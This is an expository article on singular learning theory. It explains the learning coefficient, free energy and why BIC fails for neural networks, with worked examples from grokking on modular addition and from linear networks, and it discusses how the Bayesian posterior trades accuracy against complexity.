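# The accuracy–complexity tradeoff in singular learning theory and what it predicts about the solutions neural networks learn

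## What does it mean for training to select a solution?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce exactly the same predictions. Machine-learning researchers have turned to it to help explain which solution training selects. A large network has so many parameters that a vast range of settings fit its training data, and those settings can make different predictions on other inputs. Training ends at one of them. The theory gives a formula for how much probability a Bayesian statistician should place on each kind of setting. The formula balances fit against complexity, which it measures by a geometric quantity called the learning coefficient instead of by the number of parameters.

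Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes two findings by Zhang and colleagues. Large networks reach zero error on training sets with random labels, and a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* parameters can match any labelling of *n* points in *d*-dimensional space. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything that carries over to new inputs. Yet the parameter settings that training finds usually predict well on new data from the same source, so something besides fit must be narrowing the choice.

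### Filling in an addition table

A small arithmetic task shows the choice. Addition modulo a prime *p* is addition on a clock with *p* hours, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by *p*. With *p* = 113, adding 100 and 20 gives 7, and the full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on some of the entries in tables like this one (with *p* = 97) and tested whether it could fill in the rest. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Anything it learns about the numbers must come from the entries.

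A network can get the training entries right in two ways. It can memorise them, storing an answer for each pair it has seen, or it can use a general algorithm that computes the sum and so also gives right answers on pairs outside the training set.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on 30% of the addition table modulo *p* = 113, about 3,830 pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the data, that accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. Accuracy on the training set, the usual measure, was the same for the early network and the late one.

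The group then examined what the late network was computing. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For every candidate answer *c*, it sums five waves of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), each with its own frequency *w*. All five waves peak at the right answer and tend to cancel at wrong ones. Deleting those five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it, which would not happen with a lookup table.

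But there is more than one general algorithm for modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that some architectures learn a visibly different circular procedure, and that changes in width and attention strength abruptly switch a network from one procedure to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. So the number of distinct solutions to a task depends partly on how finely one describes them.

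A network does not always arrive at a general algorithm. Power and colleagues also trained a network on the table for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, and it never generalised within their training budget, even with 95% of the entries. They concluded that it had effectively memorised the training set.

### Loss, and the procedure that lowers it

The parameters of a network are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Write *w* for one complete setting of them. Given a pair *x*, the network with setting *w* assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) to each possible answer *y*, and its error on that pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Certainty in the right answer costs 0. An even guess among 113 answers costs log 113, about 4.73 (logarithms here are natural). The training loss is the average of this error over the *n* training examples:

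$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The population loss, *L*(*w*), is the average error over the whole distribution from which the examples came. For most tasks we can only estimate it from held-out data, but in modular addition the distribution is the finished table, so we can compute it exactly. A network that has memorised its 30% of the table and guesses evenly everywhere else has a training loss of about 0 and a population loss of roughly 0.7 × 4.73 = 3.3. Real memorising networks can have a higher population loss, since a confident wrong answer adds more loss than an even guess. In one of Power and colleagues' runs, on modular division, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. A network that has learned the general algorithm has both losses near 0.

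A solution here is a parameter setting at or near a minimum of the loss, or a connected family of such settings. Memorising and computing the sum are two solutions with nearly equal training loss.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way of getting to one. It starts from a random setting. At each step it draws a small random batch of training examples, works out which direction in parameter space lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and moves a short distance that way:

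$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, \nabla \tilde{L}_k(w_k),$$

where *η* is the step size and $\tilde{L}_k$ the loss on the batch at step *k*. Because the batch is random, each step is a noisy version of the step that the full training loss would dictate. Two runs with different starting points or different batches can end at different solutions.

In practice, researchers modify the training procedure, and their changes affect which solution the network learns. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, a variant of gradient descent called AdamW that rescales the steps, and strong weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. They saw no grokking without such regularisation. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for two-layer networks with quadratic units. Networks that reach zero training loss while keeping their weights small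 generalise on modular addition, and they need substantially fewer examples than a network still in the early phase of training, when it behaves almost like a linear model. The size of the weights is therefore one factor that may determine which of several equally well-fitting solutions training selects. Singular learning theory uses Bayesian statistics to propose another, the amount of room a solution takes up in parameter space.

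### The Bayesian picture

A Bayesian learner never settles on one setting. It begins with a prior *φ*(*w*), a probability distribution over settings that stands for what is plausible before any data arrive. Weight decay has a rough counterpart here, a prior that makes large parameters improbable. The likelihood of a setting is the probability it assigns to the training answers, which is the product of its probabilities for the single examples. By the definition of training loss, that product equals $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior:

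$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\, dw.$$

The denominator $Z_n$ is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior. Statisticians use it to score the model as a whole, usually through its negative logarithm, the free energy $F_n = -\log Z_n$, where lower is better.

The same score can be computed for one region of parameter space, such as the settings around the memorising solution. Integrating over only that region and dividing by $Z_n$ gives exactly the region's posterior probability. Comparing two solutions therefore means comparing the free energies of the regions around them.

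Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 training examples. Region A has training loss 0.010 throughout and holds a millionth of the prior probability. Region B has loss 0.005 throughout but holds only a billionth. The free energy of A is 1,000 × 0.010 plus the negative logarithm of a millionth, or 10 + 13.8 = 23.8. For B it is 5 + 20.7 = 25.7. The posterior puts about seven times as much weight on A, even though A fits worse, because A holds a thousand times more prior probability. Only the loss is multiplied by the number of examples, *n*, so which region the posterior favors depends on how much data there is.

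Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, notes that the expected error of the Bayesian prediction after *n* examples equals the expected rise in free energy from *n* examples to *n* + 1. Free energy is thus a running total of prediction errors from the first example onwards, so a model that predicts poorly at first can have a high total even if it predicts well by the end. Watanabe states that the model with the lowest free energy may not be the one with the lowest expected error.

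"Learning" also means something different in the two settings. A Bayesian learner learns by seeing more examples, so *n* grows. During SGD, the training set often stays fixed while the number of steps grows. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who applies the theory to neural networks, drew this distinction in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. "Selecting a solution" therefore also has two meanings. For the posterior, it means that most of the probability is in one region. A run of SGD ends at a single point, so selection refers to how often runs from different random starts end in each region.

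### The classical rule, and why it fails for networks

Nobody can compute $Z_n$ directly for a network of any size, since the integral runs over every parameter at once. Classical statistics has an approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, credits to a 1978 paper by Schwarz:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(\hat{w}) + \frac{d}{2}\log n.$$

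Here $\hat{w}$ is the best-fitting parameter setting and $d$ is the number of parameters. The term $nL_n(\hat{w})$ decreases as the fit improves, and $(d/2)\log n$ adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ for each parameter.

Levine sketches a derivation of the penalty. Suppose exactly one setting is best and the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. With *n* examples, only settings within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best one remain plausible, because the likelihood is far lower further out. In *d* dimensions, a ball of that radius contains a share of the prior of order $n^{-d/2}$, and the negative logarithm of that share is about $(d/2)\log n$. The penalty arises because the prior was spread over many settings and the data supported very few of them.

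On the addition table, BIC absurdly ranks blind guessing far above a network that gets every entry right. Power and colleagues' transformer had about 400,000 parameters outside its embedding (the part that turns symbols into vectors). With half of the table for *p* = 97 as training data, *n* is about 4,700 and half of log *n* is about 4.2, so the BIC penalty is roughly 1.7 million. A model with no parameters that guesses evenly among the 97 answers has no penalty, and its total log loss is 4,700 × log 97, or about 21,500. Training on every entry would not change the ranking, since it would only double the guessing model's loss.

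Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that anyone who trusted BIC would almost never choose a deep network, and they attribute this to a mathematical error in how people apply BIC. Its derivation requires a single best parameter setting, with the loss curving upward in every direction around it. This holds for what Watanabe calls regular models, in which different settings always give different predictions and every small change of setting changes the predictions to first order. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

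Neural networks violate both conditions. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. If the neurons use the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the function either. This rescaling works with any positive factor, so it traces out a curve of equivalent settings. In the two-parameter model *y* = *abx*, for example, the data determine only the product *ab*, so the posterior never narrows along the curve of pairs with the right product. BIC's penalty still counts two parameters, even though the data determine only one quantity.

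If redundancy were the same everywhere, one could correct for it by lowering the parameter count once. Filan raised this in the interview, and Murfet broadly agreed that the interesting part is how redundancy varies from place to place. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing, so its incoming weights can take any value. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each of the 512 hidden neurons has 128 incoming weights. A solution that leaves neurons unused therefore has many more free directions than one that uses every neuron, even though both are solutions in the same network with the same *d*.

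BIC gives the same score to a memorising solution and a general one with equal training loss, because its penalty is the same for every solution a given network can reach. Watanabe's alternative keeps the term for fit but replaces *d*/2 with the learning coefficient, which can differ from one solution to another.

Like BIC, the new formula applies to large *n*. The transformer in the example has far more parameters than examples, so it is far from the conditions under which either formula is a theorem. Murfet conceded the same about the theory's predictions in general. The formula leaves out unknown terms that could in principle outweigh the effect even in a toy system, so the predictions need to be tested by experiment.

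### Two questions

There is no obvious reason why SGD should select solutions as the Bayesian posterior does. The posterior assigns probability to every region of parameter space, while SGD follows one noisy path from one starting point and may never come near a region that holds most of the probability. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) acknowledges that, a priori, there is little reason to expect practical training methods to prefer singular solutions. Murfet said that applying predictions about Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification at present, and Levine lists the link between the two as a central open problem.

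The other question is whether the favoured solution is the general one. In modular addition the population is the entire table, so any solution with a low population loss has to get the unseen pairs right. In most tasks, a low population loss does not guarantee a general solution. Levine describes a video-game agent trained to collect a coin in levels where the coin always sat at the right-hand end. The agent had learned to move right, which researchers discovered only when they moved the coin. "Move right" and "go to the coin" had the same population loss on the training levels, and singular learning theory does not guarantee that the rule with the lower learning coefficient is the one the designers wanted.

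## What is the learning coefficient, and why does it penalise complexity?

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly nearly optimal parameter settings become scarce as the definition of "nearly optimal" tightens. It replaces the *d*/2 of BIC in Watanabe's formula.

### Counting the settings that are nearly as good

Let $L_0$ be the lowest population loss that any setting reaches, and let $K(w) = L(w) - L_0$ be the excess loss of setting *w*. For a small tolerance ε, write *V*(ε) for the total prior probability of all settings with excess loss below ε. Under conditions that come later in this section, *V* follows a simple law as ε shrinks to zero:

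$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here *c* is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number, and *m*, the multiplicity, is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. When *m* = 1, making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 100^λ.

Furman and Lau (2024) express this in terms of information in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. It takes −log₂ *V*(ε) bits to single out the settings whose loss is within ε of the best, so once ε is small, each halving of it takes about λ more bits. λ measures complexity in the sense that a solution with a higher λ needs its parameters specified more precisely.

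Suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1 and an excess loss of *w*². The excess loss is below ε when |*w*| < √ε, which has prior probability √ε, so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 1. With *d* parameters and an excess loss of $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the settings with excess loss below ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. This gives λ = *d*/2, the number in BIC.

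Now take two parameters that appear only as a product, as in the model *y* = *abx*, and suppose the right product is zero. The excess loss is then proportional to *a*²*b*², which is zero along both axes. The settings with *a*²*b*² < ε form a cross around the axes. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, every *b* qualifies when *a* is below √ε, and for larger *a* the limit on *b* is √ε/*a*. Adding up those two parts gives

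$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

So λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2, whereas counting parameters would give λ = 1. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the region around the cross holds 5.6% of the prior probability, while an ordinary bowl, *a*² + *b*², holds less than 0.01%.

If the right product is 1 instead of 0, the excess loss is (*ab* − 1)², and the good settings form a strip of width proportional to √ε around a smooth curve. λ is still 1/2, but *m* drops to 1. The values can therefore depend on the data as well as the model. In the lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) calls this dependence a feature, because a model does generalise differently on different data.

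For any product of powers $w_1^{k_1} \cdots w_d^{k_d}$ with even exponents, the slides also give λ as the smallest of the fractions 1/$k_i$ and *m* as the number of parameters that tie for it. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, λ is 1/4, because the flatter direction contributes most of the volume near the minimum.

Most loss functions are not products of powers, but Watanabe puts them in that form using the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. The theorem guarantees a change of coordinates after which the excess loss in each patch of the new space is a product $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. The factor by which the change stretches volume is also a product of powers, $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$, up to a smooth positive multiplier. Each coordinate then has a ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and λ is the smallest ratio in any patch.

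Watanabe computes λ for a three-parameter neural network whose excess loss is (*ab* + *c*)² + *a*²*b*⁴. In one patch, he replaces *c* with a new coordinate *v*, where *c* = *ab*(*bv* − 1). The excess loss becomes *a*²*b*⁴(*v*² + 1), and the stretching factor is |*ab*²|. The ratio for *a* is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the ratio for *b* is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half the classical value of 3/2.

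### A product of two matrices

A linear network with ten inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs computes *y* = *BAx*, where *A* is a 2 × 10 matrix and *B* is a 10 × 2 matrix. It has 40 parameters, so the classical value is 20. Suppose the targets are *Tx* plus Gaussian noise, where *T* is a fixed 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2. Because *T* has rank 2, the network can reproduce it exactly. The excess loss is then proportional to the squared error between the network's output and *Tx*, averaged over inputs.

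Replacing *B* by *BG* and *A* by *G*⁻¹*A*, for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix *G*, leaves the product unchanged because *G* cancels. *G* has four free entries, so every exact solution lies on a four-dimensional surface of exact solutions. Steps in the other 36 directions change the product to first order and raise the loss quadratically. The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum therefore form a tube around the surface, with a radius of order √ε in 36 directions. Its volume is proportional to $(\sqrt{\varepsilon})^{36} = \varepsilon^{18}$, so λ = 18.

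For *q* inputs, *q* outputs and *r* hidden units, with a true matrix of rank *r*, the same count gives 2*qr* parameters, *r*² free directions, and

$$\lambda = \frac{2qr - r^2}{2} = \frac{r(2q-r)}{2}.$$

The discount from 20 to 18 is small because the network has exactly the width it needs. If it has spare hidden units, exact solutions form surfaces that cross one another, and counting directions at one point no longer settles the matter. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) with the solution for every width that can reproduce the true matrix. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, print the formula in full. For a network with *q* inputs and outputs, width *H* and true rank *r*, it reduces to

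$$\lambda = \frac{q^2}{2} - \frac{(2q-H-r)^2}{8}$$

as long as *H* + *r* is at most 2*q*, with an extra 1/8 and *m* = 2 when *H* + *r* is odd. For wider networks λ stays at *q*²/2. With ten inputs, ten outputs and a true rank of 2, the values are:

| Hidden units | Parameters | Classical value *d*/2 | λ | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 25.5 | 1 |
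| 10 | 200 | 100 | 42 | 1 |
| 18 | 360 | 180 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |

The ceiling of 50 is the classical value for a plain 10 × 10 matrix with 100 free entries. Hidden units beyond the 18th add parameters but no complexity in Watanabe's sense.

The volume can also shrink at different rates around different exact solutions of the same network. In the network with four hidden units, *B* may have rank 4 and *A* rank 2, or both may have rank 3. The number of directions that change the product is 100 − (10 − rank *B*)(10 − rank *A*), which is 52 in the first case and 51 in the second. The volume therefore shrinks as $\varepsilon^{26}$ near the first solution and as $\varepsilon^{25.5}$ near the second.

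*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the exponent around a local minimum *w*\* by counting only the settings in a small ball around *w*\* and measuring their excess loss relative to *w*\*. This exponent is the local learning coefficient, λ(*w*\*). The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local value among the best solutions, which is why the table gives 25.5 for width 4.

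### From volume to free energy

The volume law leads to Watanabe's penalty through the integral $Z_n$, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Let $w_0$ be a setting with the lowest population loss. The training loss at any other setting is $L_n(w_0)$ plus an excess $K_n(w)$ measured on the training sample. The part that does not depend on *w* comes out of the integral, which leaves

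$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) - \log\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nK_n(w)}\,dw.$$

Suppose for now that the excess on the sample equals the excess on the population, so that $K_n = K$. Instead of adding up settings by their position in parameter space, sort them by their excess loss *t*. The prior probability of an excess between *t* and *t* + *dt* is *dV*(*t*). Integrating by parts and substituting *s* = *nt* gives

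$$\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nK(w)}\,dw = \int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\,dV(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds.$$

The factor $e^{-s}$ makes every setting with an excess loss far above 1/*n* negligible. When *n* is large, only the behaviour of *V* near zero matters, and the volume law describes it:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda}e^{-s}\,ds.$$

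The last integral is a fixed number, so minus the logarithm of the whole expression is λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* plus a constant. Up to a constant, this penalty equals −log *V*(1/*n*), where *V*(1/*n*) is the share of prior probability on parameter settings whose loss is within 1/*n* of the best. Doubling the data halves this tolerance, and λ determines what fraction of *V* this removes.

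The excess loss on a sample differs from the excess loss on the population. For a setting with population excess loss *K*, the random error in $nK_n$ is about √(*nK*). The region where *K* is near 1/*n* dominates the integral, and there the error is of order 1. It multiplies the integrand by a random factor that does not grow with *n*, so it changes the constant but not λ. The hard part of the proof is controlling the error at singular points. According to Pepin Lehalleur's sketch, Watanabe does this in Hironaka's coordinates, where the error divided by √*K* is well defined and approaches a Gaussian random function.

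The theorem that Watanabe states is

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + R_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n,$$

where the remainder $R_n$ is random and settles into a fixed distribution as *n* grows, so it stays bounded in probability. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy of a small ball around one solution has the same form, with λ(*w*\*) and the local multiplicity, provided that no equally good setting in the ball has a lower coefficient than *w*\* itself.

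In a regular model, λ = *d*/2 and *m* = 1, and the expansion reduces to BIC. In a singular model, λ can be far below *d*/2, and it can never exceed *d*/2 if the prior is positive at the best settings. With 10,000 examples, the linear network with ten hidden units has a penalty of about 42 × 9.2 = 387, compared with 921 under BIC.

The two formulas also measure fit at different parameters. BIC uses $\hat{w}$, the best fit to the training sample, while Watanabe's formula uses $w_0$, the optimum for the population. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the total loss on the sample is lower at $\hat{w}$ by *d*/2 on average, a constant that BIC can ignore. In a singular model the gap is also bounded, but Watanabe warns that it is much larger than *d*/2, because $\hat{w}$ is fitted to the most favourable of many random fluctuations. He therefore considers it inappropriate to replace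 $w_0$ with $\hat{w}$ in singular models.

### The cost in prediction error

One more example raises λ log *n* by about λ/*n* and changes the log log term by much less. Since the expected rise in free energy is also the expected prediction error, the expected Bayesian generalisation error, meaning the excess of the predictor's population loss over the lowest possible value, is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

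where the last term shrinks faster than 1/*n*. Subtracting two expansions does not prove this, since a bounded remainder could still move by more than λ/*n* between one sample size and the next. Watanabe has a separate theorem for it.

With 1,000 examples, the linear network with ten hidden units has a predicted error of 0.042, compared with 0.100 under the classical theory. With 100 hidden units, the predicted error is 0.050, compared with a classical value of 1. Every added parameter increases the expected error of a regular model, but Pepin Lehalleur points out that this need not happen in singular models. The result may help explain why very large networks can predict well, but it applies to the Bayesian predictor and does not give the error of the single network that a run of SGD returns.

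### What the theorem assumes

Watanabe's proof requires a bounded parameter space with a best setting in its interior. The prior should be positive at the best settings, because otherwise λ depends on the prior as well as the loss. For example, if the excess loss is *w*² and the prior is proportional to *w*², then *V*(ε) is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, and λ is 3/2 instead of 1/2.

Modular addition with the usual log loss does not quite meet these requirements. Once a network scores the right answer highest for every entry of the table, scaling up its output weights keeps lowering the loss indefinitely, so the best settings in any bounded region lie on its boundary. Lau and colleagues also list the requirement that the model and the true distribution give positive probability to the same outcomes. The true table gives wrong answers zero probability, but a network always gives them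 some positive probability.

The log loss must also be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that near every setting it equals a convergent power series. Smoothness is not enough for the volume law. For example, $e^{-1/w^2}$ is smooth, but the settings where it is below ε have volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is not a power of ε. Networks with tanh activations are analytic, but ReLU has a kink at zero, so the excess loss of ReLU networks is only piecewise analytic.

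Pepin Lehalleur thinks one could rebuild the theory for piecewise analytic functions but calls doing so technically daunting. He says researchers set the problem aside, which seems to work well empirically. Deriving λ for piecewise analytic networks is a separate problem, which *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) addresses for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Exact values are difficult to get even for analytic models, because the singular points are usually not isolated and algebraic geometers have mostly studied λ over the complex numbers, where it never exceeds 1.

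A further condition, relatively finite variance, limits the noise in comparisons between settings. Let *f*(*x*, *w*) be the excess loss of setting *w* on the single example *x*. There must be a constant *c* > 0 such that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x,w)] \ge c\,\mathbb{E}[f(x,w)^2]$$

for every *w* near the optimum. All the best settings must also define the same probability distribution.

A coin example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model allows only probabilities of heads at or below 0.4 and at or above 0.6. Then 0.4 and 0.6 fit the population equally well. On a sample, their total losses differ by 0.405 times the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails, which is typically about 100 after 10,000 flips. The difference in total loss is therefore around 40, much larger than a penalty of ½ log *n* = 4.6, and this difference grows like √*n*.

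The variance condition always holds when the model contains the true distribution, such as when researchers generate the training labels with another network of the same design. For real data, Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is. The theory has gaps even for the matrix model. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) tested networks of width one to six on a true matrix of rank three, but had no theoretical error to compare with at widths one and two, which are too narrow to represent that matrix.

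The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution. Neighbouring words in a document are not independent, and strictly speaking, entries drawn from an addition table without repetition are not either. The table is also finite, so *n* cannot go to infinity unless examples repeat.

The formula's lower-order terms can matter at realistic sample sizes. For the excess loss *a*²*b*² with 10,000 examples and no sampling noise, the exact penalty is 3.0. The λ log *n* term alone gives 4.6, compared with 9.2 from BIC. Subtracting log log *n* lowers the 4.6 to 2.4, and the constant term accounts for the rest.

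With finite data, a regular model can also behave like a singular one. An excess loss of *w*⁴ + 0.000001*w*² has λ = 1/2, but only because the quadratic term dominates when |*w*| is below 0.001, where the excess loss is about 10⁻¹². Until there are around a trillion examples, the penalty grows as though λ were 1/4. Pepin Lehalleur argues in the theory's favour that, near a singular model, classical formulas become accurate only at very large *n*, while the formula for the nearby singular model is useful much earlier.

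### Why λ survives a change of parameters

An older way to measure a solution's complexity is by how flat the loss is around it, using the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, the classical expansion of the free energy contains the term ½ log det *H*, evaluated at the minimum, so flatter minima have lower free energy. Lau and colleagues point out that this term is ill-defined for neural networks. A single flat direction makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

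Curvature also depends on how the model is parametrised. If the excess loss is (*ab* − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both exact solutions and compute the same function, but the only non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, 2(*a*² + *b*²), is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Lau and colleagues cite Dinh and colleagues (2017) for the general objection that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes its apparent sharpness without changing what it computes. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both settings. The strip of settings with excess loss below ε is about seven times narrower near the second, but its width shrinks in proportion to √ε near both, and the learning coefficient measures only that rate.

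Lau and colleagues prove that this holds for any change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Within a small region, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume $\tilde{V}$ therefore satisfies

$$c_1 V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde{V}(\varepsilon) \le c_2 V(\varepsilon)$$

for every small ε. Constant factors cannot change the power of ε or the power of its logarithm, so λ and *m* are the same in both coordinate systems. The volume at any particular tolerance does change, which is why a measure of flatness at a fixed scale lacks this protection.

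For λ to stay the same, the inverse of the coordinate change must be smooth too. Substituting *w* = *u*³ turns an excess loss of *w*² into *u*⁶, and a uniform prior on *u* then gives λ = 1/6 instead of 1/2. The cube root is not smooth at zero, and a uniform prior on *u* puts far more probability near *w* = 0 than a uniform prior on *w* does. Converting the original prior to *u* correctly multiplies it by a factor proportional to *u*², which brings λ back to (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. Hironaka's coordinates also lack a smooth inverse at the singular points, so Watanabe's formula for λ has to include the stretching exponents $h_j$.

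Curvature still affects the free energy through the constant *c* in the volume law, which contributes to the bounded remainder. A minimum that is 100 times more sharply curved in one direction has a free energy higher by ½ log 100 ≈ 2.3 at any sample size. Raising λ by 1 adds log *n*, which is 9.2 at 10,000 examples and 13.8 at a million.

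## Which solution does the posterior favour as data grows?

A network can have many solutions, each with its own loss and learning coefficient. The posterior puts most of its weight on the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy, and that region can change as the sample grows. With enough data, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest loss, even if another has a lower learning coefficient. If several solutions tie for the lowest loss, it favours the one with the lowest learning coefficient.

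### The free energy of a region

Divide parameter space into regions A, B and so on, each with its best setting somewhere in its interior. The local free energy of region A is the usual integral taken over A alone:

$$F_n(A) = -\log\int_A \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The posterior odds of region A against region B are $e^{F_n(B)-F_n(A)}$, so if A's free energy is lower by 4.6, the odds are about 100 to 1 in its favour. With *k* regions, the free energy of the whole model is at most log *k* below the lowest free energy of any region.

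*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls this internal model selection. Free energy, a score for whole models, is used here to rank regions inside a single model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that free energy is the average total training loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The trade-off is between these two terms. The posterior can therefore favour a region less because it fits the data badly, or because it fits well only in a tiny part of the space that the prior covered.

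Since Watanabe's expansion also holds region by region, subtracting the one for A from the one for B gives

$$F_n(B)-F_n(A) = n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n - \Delta m\,\log\log n + \Delta c,$$

where each Δ is the value for B minus the value for A, and *c* collects everything that stays bounded as *n* grows. A negative total means that B holds more posterior weight. Strictly, Δ*L* is the difference in training loss. Chen and colleagues usually replace it with the difference in population loss, which is close to it in large samples.

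### Solutions with equal loss

Suppose A has a learning coefficient of 10, B has 12, and their training losses are equal. The loss term vanishes, and if the multiplicities are also equal, the odds in favour of A are *n*² times a constant, so doubling the data quadruples them. Ignoring the constant, the odds are 10,000 to 1 with 100 examples and 1,000,000 to 1 with 1,000.

By the volume law, the share of the prior on parameters with loss within 1/*n* of the best shrinks like *n*⁻¹⁰ around A and like *n*⁻¹² around B. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) derives the same polynomial rate for two equally good parameters and finds that the prior contributes only a constant factor, the ratio of its densities at the two. *Patterning* (2026) states that among neural network algorithms of equal loss, the learning coefficient determines which one the posterior favours.

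*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) embeds Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs, in a continuous space of noisy programs, so that a Bayesian learner can infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Two programs that answer every input correctly make identical predictions, so their training losses are equal on every possible sample. As *n* grows, the posterior odds increasingly favour the program with the smaller local learning coefficient.

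The *n*² rule applies only to solutions that make the same predictions, or at least whose total training losses stay close as the sample grows. Equal population loss does not guarantee this. In the coin example, the two best settings fit the population equally well, but the gap between their total training losses grows like √*n*, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log *n*.

### Solutions with unequal loss

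Now suppose B is more accurate, with a loss lower by 0.01, but also more complex, with a learning coefficient higher by 5. Its total loss is lower by 0.01*n*, and its complexity term is higher by 5 log *n*. The two amounts compare as follows, with constants left out.

| Examples | Loss saved by B | Complexity cost of B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 23.0 | A |
| 500 | 5.0 | 31.1 | A |
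| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | A |
| 4,168 | 41.7 | 41.7 | neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,000.0 | 57.6 | B |

The sample size at which the two free energies are equal is the critical sample size. Setting the difference to zero, without the constants, gives

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{-\Delta L},$$

which here means *n* = 500 log *n*, or about 4,200. Below that figure the simple solution has more posterior weight, and above it the accurate one does. Because *n* outgrows log *n*, some sample size is large enough for any fixed loss gap to outweigh any fixed gap in λ.

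More data therefore reliably favours the solution with the lower learning coefficient only when the losses are equal. If the simpler solution has the higher loss, more data favours it only up to some sample size, if at all. In this example, the simpler solution's lead grows up to 500 examples and then shrinks, and from about 4,200 examples onward the posterior favours the more accurate solution.

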